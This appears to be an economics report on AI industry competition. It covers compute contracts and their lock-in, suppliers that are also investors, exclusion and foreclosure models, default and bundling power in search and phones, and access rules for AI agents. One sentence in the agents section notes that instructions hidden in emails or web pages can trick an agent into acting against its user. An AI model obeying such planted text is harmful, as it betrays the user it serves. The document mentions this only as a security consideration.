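A developer that earns more can rent more chips. It can use them to train better models and serve more customers, and both should bring in more revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors.

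Whether this loop widens a lead depends on how revenue grows with capacity. Suppose a developer with capacity K earns

R = aK^β,

and every developer spends the same share of its revenue on the next round of capacity, at the same price. If one has K₁ and the other K₂, the ratio between them in the next round is

(K₁ / K₂)^β.

The table starts with a leader that has twice its rival's capacity.

| Round | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
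|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 3.31 |

The leader pulls away only if β is above 1, which means doubling capacity more than doubles revenue. That could happen if most customers paid only for the best model. If extra capacity mostly serves less valuable requests, β is below 1 and the rival catches up, even though both companies keep growing.

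Nobody has measured β for AI developers, but the events of 2026 count against a strong version of the loop. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about one and a half times as much computing power as Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's full accounts. Part of the difference is accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a series of articles on AI companies' finances, notes that investors had adjusted OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion to make the two companies comparable. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's quarterly revenue to about $14 billion, which is still less than Anthropic's.

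The other half of the loop, in which revenue pays for capacity, is much easier to see. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, it spent 55 per cent of a far larger revenue, so it could afford to expand quickly. But in its next expansion, from the second to the third quarter of 2026, its computing bill rose by about 77 per cent and its revenue by 47 per cent. Some of that spending was for models it will sell later, so one quarter isn't enough to judge how well the loop works.

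### How long can two developers outgrow the industry?

OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works out what would happen if the two leading developers together started with a 20 per cent share and kept growing at that pace. After t years, their share would be

20% × (4/3)^t,

which doubles when t = ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. The next table sets the world total at the start to 100.

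| Year | World total | Two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | impossible | over 100% |

For the first few years, everyone else also gets far more computing power than before, although less than the leaders do. In the fifth year, the others' capacity grows by only 28 per cent. By the sixth, the two leaders would need more chips than exist.

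Before that point, either the leaders' growth must slow or the whole industry's must speed up. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. If the leaders already used nearly all the available computing power, they could keep increasing their use fourfold a year only if this spending more than doubled annually, even allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI itself made the economy grow dramatically faster.

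Progress could continue without this growth, because chips would keep improving and developers could train new models on the chips they already had. But a developer that wanted a larger share would have to take it from another. Whether a company got any new chips could then depend on contracts it had signed years earlier.

### What a long contract buys

Developers have to arrange capacity years before they know how much their customers will need. Most large deals are at least partly take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. For example, Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. If it has used only $90 billion worth by then, it will owe Amazon the other $20 billion, subject to some adjustments.

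Some suppliers also want money in advance. IREN, a company that builds data centres, recently asked customers to prepay 45 to 55 per cent of the cost of their chips, compared with about a third for Microsoft. Developers can also reserve chips before they are made, and suppliers can reserve the memory that goes into them.

In return, the buyer pays a much lower price. In a later *Adding It Up* article, Cape Fear Advisors compared what data centre companies charge for a year's use of one megawatt of computing equipment.

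| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million | CoreWeave |
| Three years | over $20 million | IREN |
| Five years or more | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | IREN, Nscale |

At these prices, a company that needed 100 megawatts would pay about $4 billion a year on short contracts and between $1 billion and $1.9 billion on five-year ones. The true discount for a longer contract is probably smaller. The contracts cover different chips, dates and customers, and the sellers may not measure megawatts in the same way. But Anthropic, which spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, told investors that this capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. That spending and a large charge for matching donations were the main reasons it went from an operating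 profit to a loss.

A start-up that can't commit to paying for five years may therefore have to pay two or more times as much per chip as an established developer. This is a case of increasing returns, because a company with more revenue can make longer commitments, which lower its costs. The advantage lasts only while chips are scarce, since short contracts would no longer be so expensive if supply caught up with demand.

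Long contracts also help get data centres built. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised from outside investors on the strength of Anthropic's promises to pay rent. For the chips, the investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the investors, who can claim the machines if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which earns money when Google's chips sell, guarantees most of the debt.

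Broadcom's guarantee reduces the interest considerably. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent on $24 billion of debt with the guarantee, but wanted 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion without it. On the larger amount, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Some of that difference arises because investors in the guaranteed debt are also repaid first.

A further $15.2 billion paid for five data centres. The company Fluidstack rents them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

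Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced this programme, so a developer doesn't have to be enormous to borrow in this way, but it does need a supplier willing to back it. Broadcom and Google had good commercial reasons to back Anthropic, and a company without a leading model might struggle to find anyone who would do the same.

### The largest contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 per cent of all known commitments to buy AI computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic, with Microsoft third at $71 billion. The 89 per cent figure doesn't measure the two companies' share of future capacity, because Google and Meta need no contract to use their own chips, and the count includes the maximum value of contracts that may end early.

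OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. Because OpenAI is a private company, most of its contract terms are secret, and public documents don't show whether it could cancel $688 billion of its commitments. Anthropic had to describe its main contracts before it sold shares to the public. The table gives their terms as reported by Zinner and by Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The last row, on Google's contract with SpaceX, comes from *SpaceX*, by robonomics.

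| Buyer and supplier | Value | Period | How the buyer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
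| Anthropic and Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Anthropic and suppliers of Google's TPUs | $125bn to $150bn | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Cost depends on delivery, prices and use |
| Google and SpaceX | $920m a month, or about $30bn | October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days' notice after an initial period |

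Anthropic's commitments, including leases and smaller deals, total $900.9 billion and run until 2045, so it must pay for a lot of capacity long after anyone can predict which models customers will want. The Financial Times found that OpenAI expected in July 2026 to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares this figure with the company's earlier target.

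### Suppliers that are also investors

Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, Google bought about $10 billion worth and Amazon about $5 billion. Google promised up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer and the developer then spends $5 billion on that company's cloud, the cloud company has in effect accepted shares as payment for computing power.

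Microsoft and Nvidia combined investment and sales in the same way. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud (*Anthropic IPO Preview*). Broadcom has offered Anthropic up to $42 billion in loans to pay rent on chips, at 9 per cent interest that it adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). Announced investments can also shrink. Nvidia planned to put $100 billion into OpenAI but reduced this to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

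These shares give the suppliers little formal control over Anthropic. Contracts limit Amazon to 12 per cent of the company and Google to 14.99 per cent, although each can waive its own limit. The shares they bought in 2026 carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly strategic business partners.

The suppliers have more practical influence through the chips they provide. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its business to compete with it more effectively. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic is trying to depend on them less. The company has spent years on software that spreads its work across four types of chip, so it can use several suppliers at once. It has also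 begun to lease computing equipment in data centres that other companies run for it, under a programme called Anthropic Direct.

### Can a contract keep rivals out?

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) how a buyer and a seller can profit from a contract that keeps out a more efficient rival. Say a buyer values a product at $100 and the established seller can make it for $50. A rival may appear, and its cost is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100.

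Without a contract, competition brings the price down to $50 when the rival is cheaper, which is half the time. Otherwise the established seller charges $100. On average, the buyer and the established seller each gain $25.

Now the seller offers a contract with a price of $75 and an exit fee of $50. The buyer still gains $25, so it has no reason to refuse. But a rival now has to charge $25 or less to make up for the fee. One that could make the product for $40 stays out, although the established seller's cost is $50. The chance that a rival wins falls from a half to a quarter, and the seller's average gain rises to

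¼ × $50 + ¾ × $25 = $31.25.

The seller gains because the exit fee takes some of the profit that a very cheap rival would have made.

In AI, this model applies mainly to competition between cloud companies. Anthropic's promise to Google makes it harder for a new cloud company to win Anthropic's business, but doesn't directly stop a new developer from renting chips. The terms also differ from those that are best for the seller in the model. Under a full take-or-pay contract, the exit fee would be the whole $75. No rival could win the purchases it covers, and the seller's average gain would fall to $25, the same as with no contract. A seller that only wanted to profit from exclusion would set a lower fee. Take-or-pay terms make more sense as a way to reassure lenders, whom Aghion and Bolton left out of their model.

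Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) argues that a company can gain by making an input more expensive for its competitors, even if its own costs rise too. Rival developers might fear that a leader will do this with computing power. For example, a leader might reserve 100 megawatts that it doesn't need, at $12 million per megawatt a year, and so push up the price of short contracts by $5 million per megawatt a year. A rival that rents 200 megawatts on short contracts would pay $1 billion more a year, but the leader would pay $1.2 billion a year for capacity it left idle. The leader would gain only if the rival's difficulties were worth more to it than the $1.2 billion.

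At present, a leader that left chips idle would lose revenue from customers it could have served with them, as well as paying the rent. Anthropic's third-quarter spending of $5.0 billion on expensive short-term chips is also hard to reconcile with hoarding, since a company with spare chips wouldn't have needed them. Leaders can still raise rivals' costs without intending to. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause of a roughly 30 per cent rise in the hourly price of AI chips in early 2026. That increase hurt small developers as much as a deliberate one would have.

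The size of a contract therefore reveals little about whether it shuts rivals out. Other evidence would be more useful:

| Evidence | If the deal secures supply | If it shuts rivals out |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the capacity | The buyer fills it soon after delivery | It stays idle while other developers wait |
| Subletting | The buyer can rent out what it doesn't need | The contract forbids this, or the buyer refuses good offers |
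| The supplier's other customers | The supplier can sell to anyone | The supplier must refuse or delay the buyer's rivals |
| Cost of leaving | About what the supplier would lose | Much more than the supplier would lose |
| Remaining supply | Rivals can find similar chips on similar terms | Rivals can't find enough chips at a workable price |

Contracts that are harmless individually can together leave too little supply for a newcomer. If ten deals each took 8 per cent of next year's chips, only a fifth would remain to compete for, and if the deals expired in different years, a newcomer might never find enough capacity free at one time. On the public evidence, Anthropic's suppliers are free to serve its competitors, and several also serve OpenAI. Too little is known about OpenAI's contracts to tell whether its suppliers are equally free. A competition authority could demand the full contracts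 and records of how much capacity each developer actually uses.

### SpaceXAI rents chips to its rivals

Companies that own computing power do not always withhold it from competitors. SpaceX, which owns very large data centres, has become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, even though it develops its own Grok models and trails Anthropic in the market.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month. The companies have since enlarged it to about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic expects to start paying in December. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, the rent will be almost as much as Anthropic's entire monthly computing bill in the third quarter. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' accounts of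 the contract.

SpaceX also rents chips to Google, which owns more AI computing power than any other company. Google's price works out to $11.46 per chip per hour and Anthropic's original price to $5.27, though the chips may not be the same. Despite its lead, Google was apparently short enough of chips to rent them from a competitor.

SpaceX evidently valued the rent from its chips more than the harm it could have done to Anthropic by keeping them. This counts against the idea that owners will deny computing power to their rivals, at least while several owners have chips to offer. Renting also helps the leading model developers, because a developer that can earn more from a chip than its owner can is able to offer the owner a worthwhile rent. Smaller developers would have to outbid Anthropic for the same chips.

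Anthropic can't rely on this supply for long, though, because after the first months of 2027 either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told the US financial regulator that it could easily rent the chips to others or use them for its own models. According to its prospectus, quoted by Willison, SpaceX was already training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites it rents to Anthropic. If Grok became more profitable, SpaceX could take the chips back, and Anthropic would have three months to replace them.

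### What if chips get old or demand falls?

A stock of chips doesn't protect its owner for long when the industry is growing this fast. If the world total triples every year, the chips in use today will be a third of the total after one year and about 4 per cent after three. OpenAI used about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Without any new chips, its share would fall to about 0.4 per cent in three years. It has to keep buying chips to stay ahead, so a richer or more successful rival gets a new chance to overtake it every year.

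The performance per dollar of new chips has also improved by about 30 per cent a year, which compounds to about 2.9 times over four years (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). Four years into a leader's fixed-price contract, a newcomer could in theory buy the same computing power for about a third of what the leader was paying.

So far, the shortage has kept old chips valuable. CoreWeave recently renewed a contract for A100s, the generation before the H100, for three years on terms close to those of a normal one-year contract. Companies that signed long contracts before prices rose in 2026 have benefited, but they would lose out if supply caught up and market prices fell below the price they agreed to pay.

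A fall in demand would be worse, because developers have committed to their suppliers for much longer than customers have committed to them. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue by June 2026. Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are more than eighty times that amount.

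Of these, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If revenue fell by 30 per cent, the company would be about $23 billion short before it paid any staff. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could cover this gap at first. After September 2027, the payments average well over $100 billion a year until the end of 2030. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast that it expects to beat nine times out of ten. OpenAI's plans also depend on rapid growth, from revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

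The suppliers share this risk. When the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed, CoreWeave's shares fell 8 per cent and Oracle's 6 per cent in a day. Oracle has since announced that it has all the money it needs to fulfil its OpenAI contract (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026), but it still needs OpenAI to pay. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler expects companies that mainly rent out computing power to suffer more than the large clouds if the shortage eases, because they depend on expensive loans (EconoTimes, *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*, 2026). Suppliers may therefore give a struggling leader easier terms rather than let it fail, and a newcomer could hardly expect the same treatment.

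If a leader failed, newcomers might be able to rent its chips and data centres cheaply. But the companies that guaranteed the debts would be well placed to take the best of them. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data centres that investors funded based on Anthropic's plans, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying the rent.

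## Can the owners of phones, software and search decide which AI wins?

A developer with a good model and enough chips still has to reach customers, and a few companies own the phones, browsers, office programs and search engines that people use every day. Google has spread its Gemini models quickly through its own products. But ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot without a platform of its own, and few of Microsoft's office customers pay for its Copilot assistant. Platform owners may have more power over AI agents, which need permission to read messages and act inside apps.

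### Defaults, bundles and permissions

Many people keep the default and never try alternatives they might prefer, as Allcott and colleagues' experiment with Bing suggested. Google can also show people AI before they think of opening a chatbot. Ramzanali and Thayer, who have filed a court brief calling for stronger measures against Google, say that by May 2026 over 43 per cent of Google searches returned an AI Overview, a summary above the results that the user can turn into a conversation.

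Bundling means selling products together, or adding one to another at no extra charge. Suppose a customer values a rival's assistant at $20 a month and the one included free in their office software at $15. If the rival charges $12, the customer gains $8 by buying its assistant and $15 by using the bundled one, so they choose the bundled one even though they value it less. The rival would have to charge less than $5 to win the customer.

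Permissions are the third source of control. The maker of a phone's operating system decides which assistant starts when someone holds down a button, and which apps may read the screen or operate other apps. A chatbot needs only a browser tab, so it can work without most of these permissions.

### What the Google search case changed

In August 2024, the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. The remedies he ordered in September 2025 also cover Google's AI. The Department of Justice, which brought the case, lists four kinds of agreement that Google may no longer make:

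- licensing any Google app on condition that a device also carries Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app
- sharing revenue for the placement of one Google app on condition that the partner places another
- sharing revenue on condition that the partner keeps one of these products for more than a year
- stopping a partner from distributing a rival search engine, browser or AI product at the same time

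A phone maker can license Google's app store without installing Gemini. Google must now renegotiate its default contracts every year, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, a law firm's reading of the judgment, says that partners can choose defaults separately for each device and access point. A manufacturer could keep Google as the default in the browser and make another company's assistant the default on the same phone.

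Google may still pay for these positions, and it did not have to sell its Chrome browser. Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades, which gave him hope that Google would not "simply outbid competitors for distribution if superior products emerge" (quoted in ProMarket's *Will GenAI Break Google's Dominance in Search*, 2025).

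A dominant company can often outbid an equally good rival, because it is also paying to protect the profits it already makes. Suppose Google earns $30 billion a year from a group of phone users if it is their default and $12 billion if it isn't, while a rival would earn $10 billion as the default. Google can offer up to the $18 billion difference, but the rival can offer only $10 billion. To outbid Google, the rival would need a product that could earn more than $18 billion from the same users. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* notes that the court accepted that no other company could outbid Google.

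Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. The *Amicus Brief* (2026) of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stricter competition law, objects that better data will improve rivals' results without bringing them users. Allcott and colleagues' simulation of the search market supports this.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states that joined the case say Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of illegal conduct (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned and says it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly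 Verdict* (2026)). It also accuses the enforcers of demanding more than Mehta ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). The Department of Justice and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

### Apple's choice of Gemini

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Gemini. Apple had concluded that Google's technology was the "most capable foundation" for these models, according to the companies' joint statement (Google, 2026). In June, Apple presented the new assistant, Siri AI, which can draft and correct text in most apps on a device and answer questions about what the camera sees (PPC Land, *Apple turns to Google Gemini for Siri AI*).

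Ramzanali and Thayer see this as a repeat of what Google did in search, where it bought distribution before its rivals could. But in search Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year, whereas in the Gemini deal Apple is the customer. Apple also keeps the relationship with users, who talk to Siri and may not know Gemini is involved. The companies say Apple's AI will continue to run on Apple's own devices and servers, so Google may learn little from the conversations. When the contract ends, Apple could replace Gemini without its customers having to change anything.

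The two deals may still be connected. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* argues that the search payments are so much larger than the Gemini deal that Google is in effect subsidising Apple's use of its AI. No public evidence shows whether the payments influenced Apple's choice. Gemini was among the best models at the time, so Apple had a good reason to choose it regardless of the payments.

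Apple can offer other developers' AI alongside Siri AI. It already offered ChatGPT as an option in the previous version of its iPhone software. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported a plan to let users choose other companies' AI as the default for writing and image tools. Most people will probably not change the setting.

### Has distribution beaten better products?

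Google and Microsoft did not lead in AI from the start, as they would have if distribution decided the winner. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts Google's share at about 90 per cent of web searches, 72.5 per cent of mobile operating systems and 68 per cent of browser use. Microsoft's Windows runs on about 70 per cent of desktop computers.

| Product | What its owner controls | Result |
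|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No phone, browser or office software with a large user base | Over 1 billion weekly users in September 2026 |
| Gemini app | Android, Chrome and Google Search | From 650 million to over 1 billion monthly users in the year to October 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Office software with 450 million paid business seats | 15 million paid seats at the end of 2025 |

The first two rows understate ChatGPT's lead, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but may not appear in a weekly figure.

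Ramzanali and Thayer argue that control of distribution explains much of Gemini's rise. Google added Gemini to Gmail, Maps and other products, and according to the American Economic Liberties Project it paid Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones. But Google already had Search, Android and Chrome when ChatGPT overtook it in 2022. The difference in November 2025 was Gemini 3, a new model good enough that OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Distribution probably helped Google more once it had a model that people wanted to keep using.

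Copilot is stronger evidence that distribution isn't enough. Only about 3 per cent of Microsoft's 450 million business seats included a paid Copilot subscription. Besanson reports that Copilot's share of people who pay for AI fell from 18.8 per cent in July 2025 to 11.5 per cent in January 2026. Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models, which also power ChatGPT, so a poor model can't explain this. Price may partly explain it, since companies pay extra for the full version.

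Microsoft responded by opening Copilot to Anthropic, a competitor of its main supplier. In March 2026, customers could choose Anthropic's Claude for research and for work in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Besanson attributes the move to competition and regulatory pressure. It also shows that a platform owner can change the model inside its product and keep the customer, which gives the owner bargaining power over developers even if its own AI is weak.

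Meta's assistant, Meta AI, appears inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that the assistant had a billion monthly users. That figure reflects Meta's reach and doesn't measure how many people would have chosen its assistant over another.

A default also matters more when products are similar. If consumers keep treating the main AI services as substitutes, fewer people will have a reason to try anything other than the assistant that came with their phone.

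### Why agents depend more on platform owners

All the large AI companies have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026 (Colville, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, 2026). To move a dentist's appointment, an agent has to read the calendar, find the surgery's message, send a reply and perhaps pay a fee. If it can't do one of these things, the user has to step in. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, such agents may ask for passwords, financial records, health information, past messages and control of the computer, among other things.

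*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of permission. Read access lets software see a user's data on services such as Gmail, Slack or Facebook. Write access lets it send an email or add an appointment, which turns an assistant into an agent. A company that owns the services can give its own agent both. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that each company's assistant can draw on or benefit from. His organisation, the Open Markets Institute, campaigns against monopolies, but the products he lists are familiar ones such as Gmail, Android, Word and Teams.

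Apple's dispute with the European Commission is about these permissions. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. According to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*, it requires the owner of a covered operating system to give other companies' agents the same access to hardware and software features as its own agent gets. Users must also be able to remove a preinstalled agent unless it is essential. If regulators formally classify the owner's agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine, the owner must show users a screen of alternatives.

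Apple announced in June 2026 that it would not launch Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU that autumn (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). It said the European Commission's reading of the Digital Markets Act would force it to let any assistant see private data and control other apps without proper safeguards. Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri (Thurrott, *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates*). Cult of Mac reports that the Commission rejected all of Apple's proposals and that Apple could give no launch date. But *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) points out that a Commission Q&A page gives a different account of who is holding up the release.

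Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs, and iPhone owners can still install other chatbots. For now, no assistant on a European iPhone has the access that Siri AI has elsewhere. Apple has given up an advantage over rivals in Europe rather than give them the same access. Whether its safety concerns justify this depends on technical details that neither side has fully explained in public.

People could message ChatGPT on WhatsApp until Meta, which owns WhatsApp, blocked rival assistants and kept its own. The Italian competition authority and the European Commission imposed interim measures, which are orders that apply while an investigation continues, according to Claw Times, a website about AI agents. Claw Times also notes that a platform that never lets rivals in can get the same result with less scrutiny, because regulators have no sudden change to object to.

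Online shops and business software can shut out agents too. Lawfare reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean from using Slack data in their AI search tools. Amazon has also sued Perplexity over Comet, an agent that can shop for its users. The Open Markets Institute warns that an agent's success may come to depend more on its developer's connections with large platforms than on the agent's quality.

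Platform owners have real security problems to consider. Claw Times mentions 341 add-ons for one popular agent that were designed to steal users' data. Instructions hidden in an email or web page can also trick an agent into acting against its user. A platform owner that cites these risks to keep out rival agents is more convincing if it holds its own agent to the same security standard and lets in rivals that meet it.

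An independent developer built the popular AI agent OpenClaw without owning a platform. FitzGerald (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* that it runs on the user's own device, works with Claude, ChatGPT or an open model such as DeepSeek, and lets the user change models with a one-line command. This makes the choice of model easy to reverse, though OpenClaw still needs access to the user's other services. Independent agents could also grow large enough to control access themselves. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that rules written for today's large platforms may soon be outdated if AI changes how people reach businesses online.

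### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Open-weight models also depend on a platform. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, for $12.93 billion. The US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could tie the site's users to Nvidia's chips and CUDA, the proprietary software programmers use to run those chips (Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*). Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other companies' chips, clouds and models, and European regulators are examining that promise.

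The EU may not be able to review the purchase in the usual way. It normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU revenue, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. The EU reviewed Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai although that company was also too small, and Nvidia challenged its decision to do so. The European Court of Justice is due to rule on 16 December.

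If Nvidia favoured its own chips on Hugging Face, open models would remain free to download but might work less well on competing hardware. That could strengthen Nvidia's position in chips, the most concentrated layer of the AI industry, without much reducing competition between models.

### When the model supplier is also a competitor

Frontier developers can become gatekeepers too, because they sell their models to companies whose products compete with their own. Anthropic sells Claude to the makers of coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and competes with them through Claude Code. Besanson's paper models how a supplier in this position could gain by giving rival applications slower service, lower usage limits or fewer features. Economists call this foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them an input or supplying it on worse terms.

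In a simplified example, a supplier earns $5 a month on each of a rival app's 100,000 users and $20 on each user of its own app. It slows the rival's service, and 10,000 of the rival's users leave, and 4,000 of them switch to the supplier's app. The supplier gains 4,000 × $20 = $80,000 and loses 10,000 × $5 = $50,000, so it is $30,000 a month better off.

Besanson's condition for worse service to rivals compares the same gain and loss:

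αms_U(1 − s_U + s) > pρη/q.

The left side is what the supplier gains from favouring its own app. This gain depends on how much of an app's quality comes from the model (α), the profit margin on the supplier's app (m), and the market shares of that app (s_U) and of each rival (s). The right side is the revenue the supplier loses when poor service drives rivals away. This loss depends on the price of access to the model (p), the probability that a rival enters the market (ρ), how strongly entry responds to service (η) and the quality of service rivals receive (q). A supplier that earns a lot from selling access, like Anthropic, therefore has less reason to harm its customers.

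The economic model assumes one dominant supplier, although Besanson counts three large ones in the business market: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the example above, the rival could respond by moving its other 90,000 users to a competing AI model. The supplier would then lose another $450,000 a month, far more than it had gained. Besanson defends the assumption because a product built around one AI model can be hard to move, but accepts that the incentive weakens where software makes switching easy.

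A supplier could avoid this loss by waiting. In a two-period version of the model, the supplier treats all apps equally at first so that they build on its technology, then gives rivals worse service once leaving has become expensive. It makes their service as bad as it can without driving them away.

Besanson also applies the model to real companies and finds the strongest incentives at Google, with a gap in service of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. This number is inconsistent with the paper's formulas, which set the quality of the supplier's service to its own app at αms_U(1 − s_U)/γ, where γ reflects the cost of good service. With the paper's values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4, γ = 1), neither that quality nor the gap can exceed 0.08, because s_U(1 − s_U) is at most 0.25. Besanson calls the figures illustrative, but they are too unreliable even to rank the companies.

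Direct evidence of such treatment is lacking. In early 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse shortly before Anthropic released its successor, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a temporary shortage of chips could have had the same effect. He suggests that researchers test for such treatment by sending identical requests through a developer's own app and through the access it sells to others, at the same times of day over several months. Lasting differences in speed or features would need an explanation.

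### Models that only selected customers can use

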